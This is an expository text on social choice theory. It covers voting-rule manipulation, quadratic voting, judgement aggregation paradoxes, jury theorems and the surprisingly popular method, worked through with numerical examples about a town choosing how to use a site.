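Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply to Sen in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the observer's measures of well-being must also work as expected-utility numbers. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore use a weighted sum of those same measures. This answers Sen only for readers who accept that the ranking can be extended this way, and the weights can still be unequal.

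### Comparing one person's 8 with another's

Suppose second choices in the town are worth 5, so that the square leads the shops by 625 to 525. Doubling every number for the 40 residents who like the shops best doesn't change their rankings or their choices between gambles, but it puts the shops ahead by 925 to 825. The choices these residents make for themselves therefore can't show which set of numbers is right.

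Sen's framework makes this problem precise. It asks, for each standard, which changes to the numbers should make no difference to the result. The more changes a standard can tolerate, the less a group needs to know about its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice gives the conditions:

| Standard | Comparison it needs between people | Changes that never affect the result |
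|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner or Borda count | None | Any change that keeps each person's order |
| Maximin | Who is better off | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone |
| Highest welfare | Who gains or loses more | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount, and adding a separate constant for each person |
| Fewest people below a poverty line | Who is below the line | Any order-preserving change that keeps each person on the same side of the line |
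| Prioritarian sum | Levels, gains and a common zero | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount |

A separate constant for each person does no harm to the welfare standard because it adds the same amount to every option's total.

Measuring strength of preference is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Sen (1999) points out that the result still holds when a group knows the exact spacing of each person's utilities but can't compare them across people. If the group knows who is better off than whom, even without knowing by how much, some rules, such as maximin, meet all of Arrow's conditions.

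Sen also argues that rough comparisons can be useful. Nobody needs an exact scale to judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In the vote on late opening, the neighbours' losses came to 490 and the other residents' gains to 51, so late opening does more harm than good unless the numbers overstate the losses, relative to the gains, by a factor of more than 9.6. For the choice between the square and the shops, at 625 to 525, a relative error of about 1.2 times would be enough to change the result.

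Honest scores can also mislead because people who have lived with deprivation for a long time may lower their hopes and take pleasure in small improvements. Their reports can then understate how badly off they are, so Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be. This comparison may suit a government measuring poverty, but it is less useful to a town choosing between a square and a park.

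### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Even if everyone agreed on a scale, people might not report their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects almost every voting rule. Suppose a rule *f* accepts every possible profile of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win. Call it *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get an option they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In symbols, there is no profile (R₁, …, Rₙ), person i and false ranking R′ᵢ such that

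f(R₁, …, R′ᵢ, …, Rₙ) Pᵢ f(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ).

The theorem states that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof of the theorem for rules under which an option wins if everybody ranks it first. Much of the proof relies on the fact that, if no voter can ever gain by lying, a winning option a must still win after a voter changes their ballot without moving any option from below a to above it. Suppose c won instead. If the old ballot ranked c above a, a voter who held those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranked a above c, so does the new one, and a voter who held the new ballot's preferences would gain by submitting the old ballot.

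Call a set of people *decisive* if an option wins whenever they all rank it first.

1. If everyone's first choice is either a or b, one of those two wins. Take the case where a's supporters all rank b second, and suppose some third option wins. Let a's supporters move b to the top one at a time. When they have all done so, b is everyone's first choice and wins. Somebody's move must therefore have been the first to replace a third option with a or b, and that person gained by lying. A longer version of the argument covers the remaining ballots.

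2. If a wins when a set of people rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, the set is decisive. The outsiders can't lower a any further, so the set can always get a. To show that it can also get b, let its members rank a first and b second, while the outsiders rank c first and b last. Option a wins. Now let the members swap a and b one at a time. No third option can start winning, because the member who let it in would gain by swapping back. By step 1 the winner at the end is b or c, so it must be b. The outsiders rank b last, so the set can always get b as well.

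3. Any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller one. Pick a member, k. Let k and all the outsiders rank a first and b last, and let the other members rank b first and a last. By step 1, a or b wins. If b wins, the other members are decisive without k, by step 2. If a wins, Ninjbat shows that it keeps winning even after everyone except k has moved it to last place, so k is decisive alone.

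The whole electorate is decisive, so repeating step 3 eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

Asking people to score the options doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard's (1973) *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* covers every voting system in which chance plays no role, whatever people write on their ballots. It shows that unless there is a dictator or fewer than three possible results, somebody will sometimes have to guess how others will vote to know which ballot serves them best.

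The exceptions are narrow. Nobody has a reason to lie under majority rule with two options, or when preferences are single-peaked and the group chooses the median voter's favourite. In the town, a shop supporter who pretended to want the park could only move the result from the square towards the park.

Adding chance to the voting rule helps a little. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that Gibbard later proved a strategy-proof lottery must be a random choice among rules that use only one person's ballot or allow only two options to win. Drawing one resident's ballot at random meets this condition, but when second choices are worth 8, it gives the town an average welfare of 575, compared with 600 for the shops and 850 for the square.

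Some researchers have hoped that finding a false ballot that helps the voter would be too hard. Conitzer and Walsh report that under plurality rule or the Borda count, a simple algorithm quickly finds such a ballot if one exists and the other ballots are known. For instant runoff the problem is *NP-hard*, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in a town choosing among three options, because a voter can try all six rankings.

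### How the residents could manipulate the vote

In the simple poll, the 35 park supporters get the shops, their last choice. If they all vote for the square instead, it wins by 60 to 40, and they get their second choice. Only sixteen of them need to switch, since the square would then have 41 votes to the shops' 40.

It is hard to call this an abuse, because it elects the Condorcet winner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call such manipulation "sincere", because the voters support a compromise that they prefer to the likely winner. They object only to insincere manipulation, and plurality rule is not vulnerable to it.

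Conitzer and Walsh are more concerned about tactical voting. Whether park supporters switch to the square depends on the result they expect. If the town has just published a survey with the square in last place, they may think that it has no chance and stay with the park. An option that most people like can then lose because nobody knows how popular it is. Tactical voting also favours well-informed voters and takes effort that people could spend on something else.

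Under the Borda count, the square wins an honest vote, and the shop supporters have a reason to lie. They can move the square from second place to last, below the park, which they actually like least. Each false ballot takes a point from the square and gives one to the park:

| Shop supporters who rank the square last | Shops (A) | Square (B) | Park (C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 125 | 70 | Square |
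| 21 | 105 | 104 | 91 | Shops |
| 30 | 105 | 95 | 100 | Shops |
| 34 | 105 | 91 | 104 | Shops |
| 40 | 105 | 85 | 110 | Park |

The plan works only if between 21 and 34 of the 40 supporters cast false ballots. If all 40 do, they get the park instead. Each supporter has to decide without knowing how many others will cast a false ballot.

The square's supporters can make the result worse. If 30 shop supporters put the square last and the square's 25 supporters respond by putting the shops last, the park wins with 125 points, against 95 for the square and 80 for the shops, even though 65 residents like the park least. This manipulation is insincere in Dowding and van Hees's sense, and a serious drawback of a rule that did well when everyone was honest.

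### Approval and score voting

*Approval voting* lets people support as many options as they like, and the option with the most support wins. Suppose each resident approves every option worth more than the midpoint between their best and worst. If second choices are worth 8, everyone approves the square and it wins with 100 approvals. If they are worth 1, each resident approves only their favourite and the shops win with 40. In both cases, the winner has the highest welfare. But if second choices are worth 4, the shops still win even though the square has higher welfare (550 to 500), because a yes or no carries only a little information about how strongly someone prefers an option.

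The result also depends on tactics. When second choices are worth 8, the shops win by 65 to 60 if their 40 supporters withhold approval from the square. If the square's supporters also withhold approval from the shops, the square wins by 60 to 40. Voters have no reason to withhold approval from their favourite, but to decide whether to approve a second choice, they have to guess how everyone else will vote.

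*Score voting* lets people give each option points on a scale, often from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10. If everyone scores honestly and uses the scale in the same way, it adds up their utilities. But voters can gain by exaggerating. If second choices are worth 8 and the shop supporters give the square 0 instead of 8, the square's total falls from 850 to 530, and the shops win with 600. If everyone reacts by using only the top and bottom of the scale, score voting becomes approval voting. Neither method gives voters a fixed budget of points, so a bloc can agree to exaggerate without giving anything up.

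### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting makes exaggeration expensive by charging people for each vote they cast for or against a proposal. The total price rises with the square of the number of votes, so 10 votes cost 100 times as much as one. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which uses real money and shares out each person's payment among the other voters.

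Suppose that in the vote on late opening, the convenience is worth $10 to each of the 51 residents who gain, and avoiding the lost sleep is worth $100 to each of the 49 neighbours. Casting *v* votes costs 10*v*² cents. Everyone expects each extra vote they cast to raise their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points.

For a resident who gains, each vote is worth 2 per cent of $10, or 20 cents. The first vote costs 10 cents and the second would cost another 30, so the resident buys one. For a neighbour, each vote is worth $2. The tenth vote costs $1.90 and the eleventh would cost $2.10, so the neighbour buys ten. Late opening loses by 490 votes to 51, which matches the ratio of total losses to total gains.

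The squaring matters because it makes the price of one more vote rise in step with the number already bought. At a flat price of 50 cents a vote, the residents who gain would buy nothing and the neighbours would buy as many as they could afford. Georgescu and colleagues cite a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that only a quadratic price leads to the option with the highest welfare, if everyone agrees on the chance that an extra vote will matter. That is a strong assumption. In a contest as lopsided as 490 to 51, it is hard to see why anyone would put the chance at 2 percentage points. A dollar also means more to a poor neighbour than to a rich one, so what people pay is not a reliable way to compare how strongly they feel.

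Giving everyone the same budget of credits to spread over several issues removes the effect of wealth. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) calculates an issue's votes by taking the square root of the credits each person puts on it and adding up the results. If each resident has 100 credits for four issues, and the 49 neighbours put everything on late opening, they cast 10 votes each, or 490 in total. The other 51 residents spread their credits evenly and cast 5 votes each on late opening, or 255. The neighbours still win, but they have no say on the other three issues. How people divide their credits shows which issues matter most to each of them, but not who cares most overall, because someone with a great deal at stake in all four issues has no more influence than someone who barely cares about any of them.

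Collusion is a bigger problem here than under ordinary voting, because votes cost less when they are spread among several people. One neighbour pays $10 for ten votes, but ten friends who cast one vote each pay $1 in total. Credits have the same weakness. Suppose one resident cares only about late opening and another only about a bus stop. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes, but if both split their credits evenly between the two, each issue gets 14.1. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this gain, a factor of √2, and argues that such deals are more likely to hold when the same people vote together repeatedly. Someone who expects no future favours gains more by breaking the deal.

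Georgescu and colleagues prove that when a single ballot offers several options, a person can still gain under quadratic voting by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite, as the park supporters did in the poll.

Experimental evidence suggests that ordinary voters can use such systems. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, tested a simpler system related to quadratic voting, in which people get a stock of votes and can save them for the decisions they care about most. The best strategy is difficult to calculate, and participants didn't find it, but they cast more votes when they cared more. That was enough to bring the group's gains very close to what theory predicted for perfect play.

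Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared storable votes and quadratic voting with majority voting, using two samples of Californians and four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They resampled the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each sample. Both systems let some minorities win and raised average welfare. According to the discussion paper on the experiment, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, quadratic voting raised welfare more but also produced more minority victories that lowered it. In a 2020 version, Casella and Sanchez add that welfare became less unequal. The participants' votes didn't decide any law, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave, or collude, if a real law were at stake.

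### How much a little information helps

A group may not need a detailed scale of preference strength. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) uses the spatial model and assumes that each voter reports which option they prefer and whether that preference is strong. A preference is strong if the other option is at least some fixed number of times as far from the voter as the preferred one.

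With two options, this extra answer lowers the best possible distortion from 3 to 1.83, if a preference counts as strong when the other option is at least about 2.4 times as far away as the preferred one. One way to achieve this is to count each strong preference as 2.4 ordinary ones. In the earlier example of two sites 2 kilometres apart, a tied vote could triple the total distance. With the extra answer, the people living at B would report a strong preference and those near the midpoint a weak one, so B would win easily.

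| What the group knows | Worst-case cost ratio, two options |
|---|---|
| Which option each person prefers | 3 |
| Only the preferences of people for whom the other option is at least twice as far | 2 |
| Everyone's preference, and whether it is strong | 1.83 |
| Exactly how many times further the other option is for each person | 1.41 |

In the worst case, knowing only what the passionate voters want is more useful than knowing what everyone wants but not how strongly. Even exact ratios leave some loss, because they compare one person's distances with each other, not with anyone else's.

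For longer lists of options, the single extra answer gave a guarantee of 3.35. The best rule using only rankings has since improved on that, but exact ratios still do better, with a guarantee of 2.

All of these figures assume honest answers. If the town counted each strong preference on late opening as 2.4 votes, the neighbours would win by about 118 to 51. But the other 51 residents could call their preferences strong too, and late opening would again pass by 51 to 49. Abramowitz and colleagues reply that groups often learn how strongly people feel from what they give up or risk, such as donations, hours of volunteering or their reputation in a debate. These signals are harder to exaggerate than a tick in a box, but they also depend on how much money and free time people have.

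## When opinions are judgements: linked questions and questions with a right answer

The residents who voted on the empty site were expressing a *preference*, meaning what they wanted, which can't be true or false. A *judgement*, such as "the site is safe to build on", is a claim about how things are, and it can be wrong even if everybody agrees with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods notes that a ballot may express a voter's personal preferences or a judgement about which candidate is stronger. Ballots don't always show which of these they express. The encyclopedia's article *Jury Theorems* (2021) points to presidential elections, where it is unclear whether the question is who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

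Suppose the town asks its 100 residents, "Would a market square be good for the town?" Sixty take this to mean "Would you like one?", and 42 of them answer yes. The other 40 take it to mean "Would it earn back its cost?", and 10 of them answer yes. The town announces that 52 per cent are in favour. But if both groups are typical of the town, about 70 per cent of residents would like a square and about 25 per cent expect it to pay for itself, so the published figure measures neither opinion.

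The two kinds of opinion also need different follow-up questions. If 49 neighbours dislike late opening, the town should find out how much they dislike it, but if 49 people think a bridge is about to collapse, it should find out what they know.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Fay, Gus and Hana sit on a planning committee whose rule is to build only if the site is safe and demand is sufficient. All three agree that there are no other obstacles.

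| | Is the site safe? | Is demand sufficient? | Should the town build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gus | Yes | No | No |
| Hana | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee votes 2 to 1 that the site is safe and 2 to 1 that demand is sufficient, then votes 2 to 1 against building. These majority answers are inconsistent even though each member's own answers are consistent. This can happen because a different pair of members makes up the majority on each condition, and only Fay belongs to both.

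This is the *discursive dilemma*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to in the 1980s in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most of the judges can agree that the contract was valid, and most can agree that the defendant broke it, while most still find the defendant not liable.

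*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore passes by 2 to 1, yet all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

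The linked questions can come up at different meetings. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting any other spending. Each vote could reflect what most members think, but the party would still have a programme it could fund only by borrowing.

### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Write P for "the site is safe" and Q for "demand is sufficient". A group of two or more people has to accept or reject P, Q, "P and Q", and the negations of all three. Each person's answers are *complete* (they accept each statement or its negation), *consistent* (they never accept both) and *deductively closed* (they accept whatever follows from the statements they accept). The theorem concerns procedures that meet three conditions:

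- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of such answers.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who gave which answers.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No procedure that meets these conditions always gives the group a set of answers that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

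The committee's votes are enough to prove this for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, the result for a statement can depend only on how many people accept it, and statements with equal support must get the same result. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the committee must accept all three or none.

If the committee accepts P, Q and "not both", it must also accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none of the three, it has rejected "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the committee has not accepted P.

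The proof extends to any larger odd number of members. Adding two members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, gives each of the same statements one more supporter. In an even-numbered group, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group would have to accept both or neither.

This theorem is a counterpart to Arrow's theorem for judgements, but neither is a trivial corollary of the other, as List and Pettit's companion paper *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* explains.

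### What each way out costs

The committee could vote only on the premises and deduce the decision from the results. It would then build, and it could publish its reasons. But it would overrule the two members who oppose building, and in the employees' case the same procedure would impose a sacrifice that nobody supports.

The group also has to agree on which statements are the premises. Logic doesn't settle this, because people may be more confident in a conclusion than in the arguments for it. Gus might be confident that the project is a bad idea and doubt the safety report for that reason.

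Voting on premises also gives people a reason to lie. Gus thinks the site is safe but demand is too low. If he votes honestly, the town builds. If he says the site is unsafe, that premise fails by 2 to 1 and he gets the decision he thinks is right. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) lists this kind of strategic voting, along with inconsistency, as a general problem for groups that combine judgements.

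If the committee votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't build. Members have no incentive to misstate their view of the site, and they can decide together even if they disagree about the reasons. But the committee can't explain its decision in terms of safety or demand, because a majority sees no problem with safety and a majority sees no problem with demand. This may not matter to friends choosing a restaurant, but it matters to a court, whose reasons guide later cases.

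Instead of deciding each question separately, the committee could choose a whole set of answers that fits together. Reversing its view on any one of building, safety or demand would remove the contradiction, but the three resulting sets are tied. Each is identical to one member's answers and matches five of the nine individual answers in the table. Somebody has to break the tie, and if the committee gives that power to a chair, it no longer treats its members equally.

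The group could also require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that with *k* statements to decide, counting a statement and its negation as one, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. For P, Q and "P and Q", an answer would need more than two thirds of the votes. Each accepted answer is then rejected by fewer than a third of the members, so at least one member must accept them all, and that member's answers are consistent. However, a higher threshold can leave questions undecided. No answer in the committee has more than two thirds of the votes, so the committee would decide nothing.

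The problem doesn't arise when an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are that person's answers and fit together. This resembles Black's result about single-peaked preferences, except that the line is made up of people instead of options. Fay, Gus and Hana can't line up in this way, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

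### Popular sentences, unpopular summary

A set of popular answers can be unpopular as a whole, even when the questions have no logical connection. Suppose five people are drafting a statement about their high street, with one sentence on parking, one on benches and one on opening hours. Each person says whether they agree with each sentence.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentences accepted |
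|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| In favour | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |

Every sentence has majority support, so a secretary might put all three in the statement. But three of the five people each disagree with two of the sentences. This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same pattern of votes in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. They point out that if people support whichever text they agree with more, a statement that says the opposite on all three points would win by 3 to 2.

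Several votes can combine into a result that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods gives an example from Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker in which 13 people vote on three proposals. "No" wins each vote by 7 to 6, but none of the 13 voted no on all three.

Anyone who assembles a summary from separately popular points runs this risk, including an AI tool that writes a statement for a group. Asking people about the whole text guards against this, but it doesn't always produce a winner. If the secretary replaces sentence 3 with its opposite, four of the five people agree with most of the statement. The original still beats the amended version by 3 to 2, because the two differ only in sentence 3. The original loses to its complete opposite, also by 3 to 2. The complete opposite loses to the amended version by 2 to 1, with two people indifferent,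 so the three texts form a majority cycle.

Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone agrees on how much each point matters, only a text with the majority's answer on every point can be unbeaten. Any other text loses to a version that replaces one of its minority answers with the majority's. So when the text with all the majority answers also loses to some other text, as it does here, every possible text loses to another.

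Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the sentences have at least 75 per cent support on average. The paradox requires more than half of the people to each accept fewer than half of the sentences. Average support is then below 75 per cent, even if everyone else accepts all of them. On the high street, average support was 60 per cent.

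Baharav and colleagues show that no alternative text can beat the summary if each of its sentences has at least 75 per cent support and everyone gives the sentences the same weights. But there may still be nobody who accepts the whole summary. With four sentences, for example, each quarter of the group could reject a different one, leaving each sentence with 75 per cent support.

Counting sentences also assumes that they all matter equally. If person 1 cares only about parking, the high-street statement gives that person everything they want, and it then has majority support. But the problem can get much worse when people weigh the points differently. Baharav and colleagues construct cases with only two sets of weights in which every text with majority support is very far from the majority's answers on the separate points.

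### When more heads are better

Some questions have a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a site will flood. In 1785, Condorcet published a classic argument for using polls to answer such questions, now called his *jury theorem*.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person independently has the same probability *p* of being right, where *p* is more than 1/2. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises with the group's size and approaches 1.

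With three people who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

With 101 such people, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.98. The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, so in a large group the share of correct votes will almost certainly be close to 60 per cent, which is more than half. By the same reasoning, if each person is right with probability 0.4, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

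The weak point is independence. People read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses, and if the evidence is misleading, it misleads many of them at once. Suppose the residents all rely on one flood report. There is a 70 per cent chance that the report is sound, in which case each person is right with probability 0.75. If it is misleading, each is right with probability 0.25. On average, a single person is still right 60 per cent of the time, but a crowd gains much less from its size:

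| Number of people | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

The majority will be right only about as often as the report is sound, however many residents vote. Secret ballots stop residents from copying one another, but they can still be misled by the same report.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. If we take a particular flood report as given, the residents' remaining errors may well be independent. But if that report is misleading, each resident is more likely to be wrong than right. A more realistic theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, assumes only that evidence tends to help more often than it misleads. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but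 even an enormous group can be wrong.

When members differ in knowledge, a group can also do worse than its best-informed member. An engineer who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The committee's majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the other two can outvote the engineer.

When the answer is a number, a group can combine estimates instead of votes. Francis Galton, for example, took the median of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* finds that the median performs better overall than the average. The median is harder to distort. If five people guess 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the last changes their guess to 100, the average rises from 12 to 29.2 but the median stays at 12.

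### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote gives an informed minority no way to show that it is informed. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose also asking everyone to predict how other people will answer. The group then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is actually further west. Suppose 30 per cent of people know this, and they expect only 15 per cent of others to say west. The other 70 per cent expect 10 per cent to say west. The average prediction is then

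0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 per cent.

"West" gets 30 per cent of the vote, far more than predicted, so the method picks it even though "east" gets 70 per cent.

When an answer gets more support than people predicted, that can be a sign that it is right. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would say yes if it weren't. People know roughly how the vote would go in either case, but not which case is real, so they predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say yes. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 60 per cent do, and the correct answer, "no", gets more support than predicted.

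A natural alternative is to give more weight to confident voters, but even ideal reasoners can defeat that approach. Prelec and colleagues construct idealised versions of two questions, about Philadelphia and about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The votes and the confidence levels are identical, and only the predictions differ:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
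|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because the votes and confidence are the same for both. Under the model's assumptions, the surprisingly popular answer is always the one that the available evidence best supports.

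Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48 per cent, but was only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

The art study shows how the surprisingly popular method can help. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise a piece sensibly guess a low price, and the majority therefore gives nearly everything a low valuation. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

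The choice of questions probably makes the method look better than it is. Every item about state capitals named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital, as in the Philadelphia question. For the general-knowledge study, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier trials. The majority may be right more often in an ordinary poll, which would leave fewer errors for the method to correct.

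Later researchers tried the method on events that hadn't happened yet. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) used it to forecast a season of American football from the answers of people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported that it picked the winner in 174 of 256 games. After finding a coding error, they corrected the figure to 170 and concluded that the method did slightly worse than the same people's most common prediction.

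Rutchick and colleagues then ran three studies of their own, and used quizzes to check who really knew the subject:

| Predictions | Participants | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | Everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections in 2018 | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections in 2018 | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
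| 110 US elections in 2018 | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did best among people with proven knowledge, but the gains were small. In the elections, its advantage among top scorers was three and a half races out of 110. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in every study. These results fit the theory, in which the method relies on a minority who know something that others don't and who realise that they are a minority. Nobody can know next Sunday's score in the way that some people know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

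The method can also fail when the voters are AI language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combined answers from several models, using each model's answer to estimate how the others would answer instead of asking for predictions. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer did worse than a majority vote, so the researchers proposed an inverted version of the rule.

People can manipulate the predictions too. Someone who wants an answer to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will, which makes its support look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that prove surprisingly popular, a scheme designed to make honesty the best strategy. Confusion does less damage than manipulation, because people who have no idea how others will vote tend to predict an even split, which only pulls the result back towards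 the majority's answer.

The method is still unsuitable for preferences. Suppose residents of the original town expected the park to get 20 per cent of first choices. It got 35 per cent, much more than predicted, but only because residents had underestimated how many of their neighbours wanted a park, and the other 65 of the 100 residents still ranked it last.

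## Choosing several answers instead of one

Many groups can choose several options, unlike a town deciding what to build on its one empty site. A festival needs a programme, an employer needs a shortlist, and a summary of residents' opinions can contain more than one opinion. Some of the obstacles to choosing a single winner disappear when a group can choose a short list instead.

In the majority cycle, whatever the town built, about two thirds of the residents preferred another option. If the site had room for both the shops and the square, only the park would be left out, and only the 32 residents who ranked it first would prefer it to both. Any other pair would do about as well, since no option was the first choice of more than 35 residents.

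A *Condorcet winning set* is a set of options such that, for every option outside it, fewer than half of the people prefer that option to every member of the set. A Condorcet winner by itself forms such a set. The computer scientists Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 and asked how many options such a set might need.

### How many options are enough

*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) recounts that researchers first found a limit on the size of the set that grows slowly with the length of the list. A short argument gives a limit of this kind when no head-to-head vote is tied. On average, an option beats half of its rivals, so at least one option beats half or more. Adding that option to the set and crossing off everything it beats removes at least half of the list, and the same step can be repeated on whatever remains until no options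 are left. A list of 1,000 options therefore needs a set of at most nine, and a list of a million needs at most 19. Every option outside the set loses to some member of it, so fewer than half of the people can prefer it to all of them.

Elkind and her colleagues also showed that two options are not always enough. Suppose 15 people are choosing among five designs for shops, five for a square and five for a park:

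| People | Favourite use | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shops | Square | Park |
| 5 | Square | Park | Shops |
| 5 | Park | Shops | Square |

Everyone ranks all five designs for one use ahead of any design for the next use. The five people in each row rank the designs in different orders: 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234.

If a set of two contains two designs for shops, ten of the 15 people prefer any park to both. If it contains shops 3 and one of the squares, ten people prefer shops to squares, and eight of those ten rank shops 2 above shops 3, so a majority of 8 to 7 prefers shops 2 to both members of the set. The profile is symmetric across uses and designs, so every other pair fails in the same way. If a set of three has one design for each use, no majority prefers another design to all three, because only the five people who like that design's use best could do so.

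According to *Winning in the Limit* (2026), work by Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang in 2020 implied that 32 options are always enough, however long the list. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Vetta and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to six, and *A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) to five.

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short proof of the last result, using a lottery over the options. An option counts as "high" for a voter who would prefer it to a random draw from the lottery more than 66.9 per cent of the time.

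1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a lottery for which no option is high for more than 33.1 per cent of voters.
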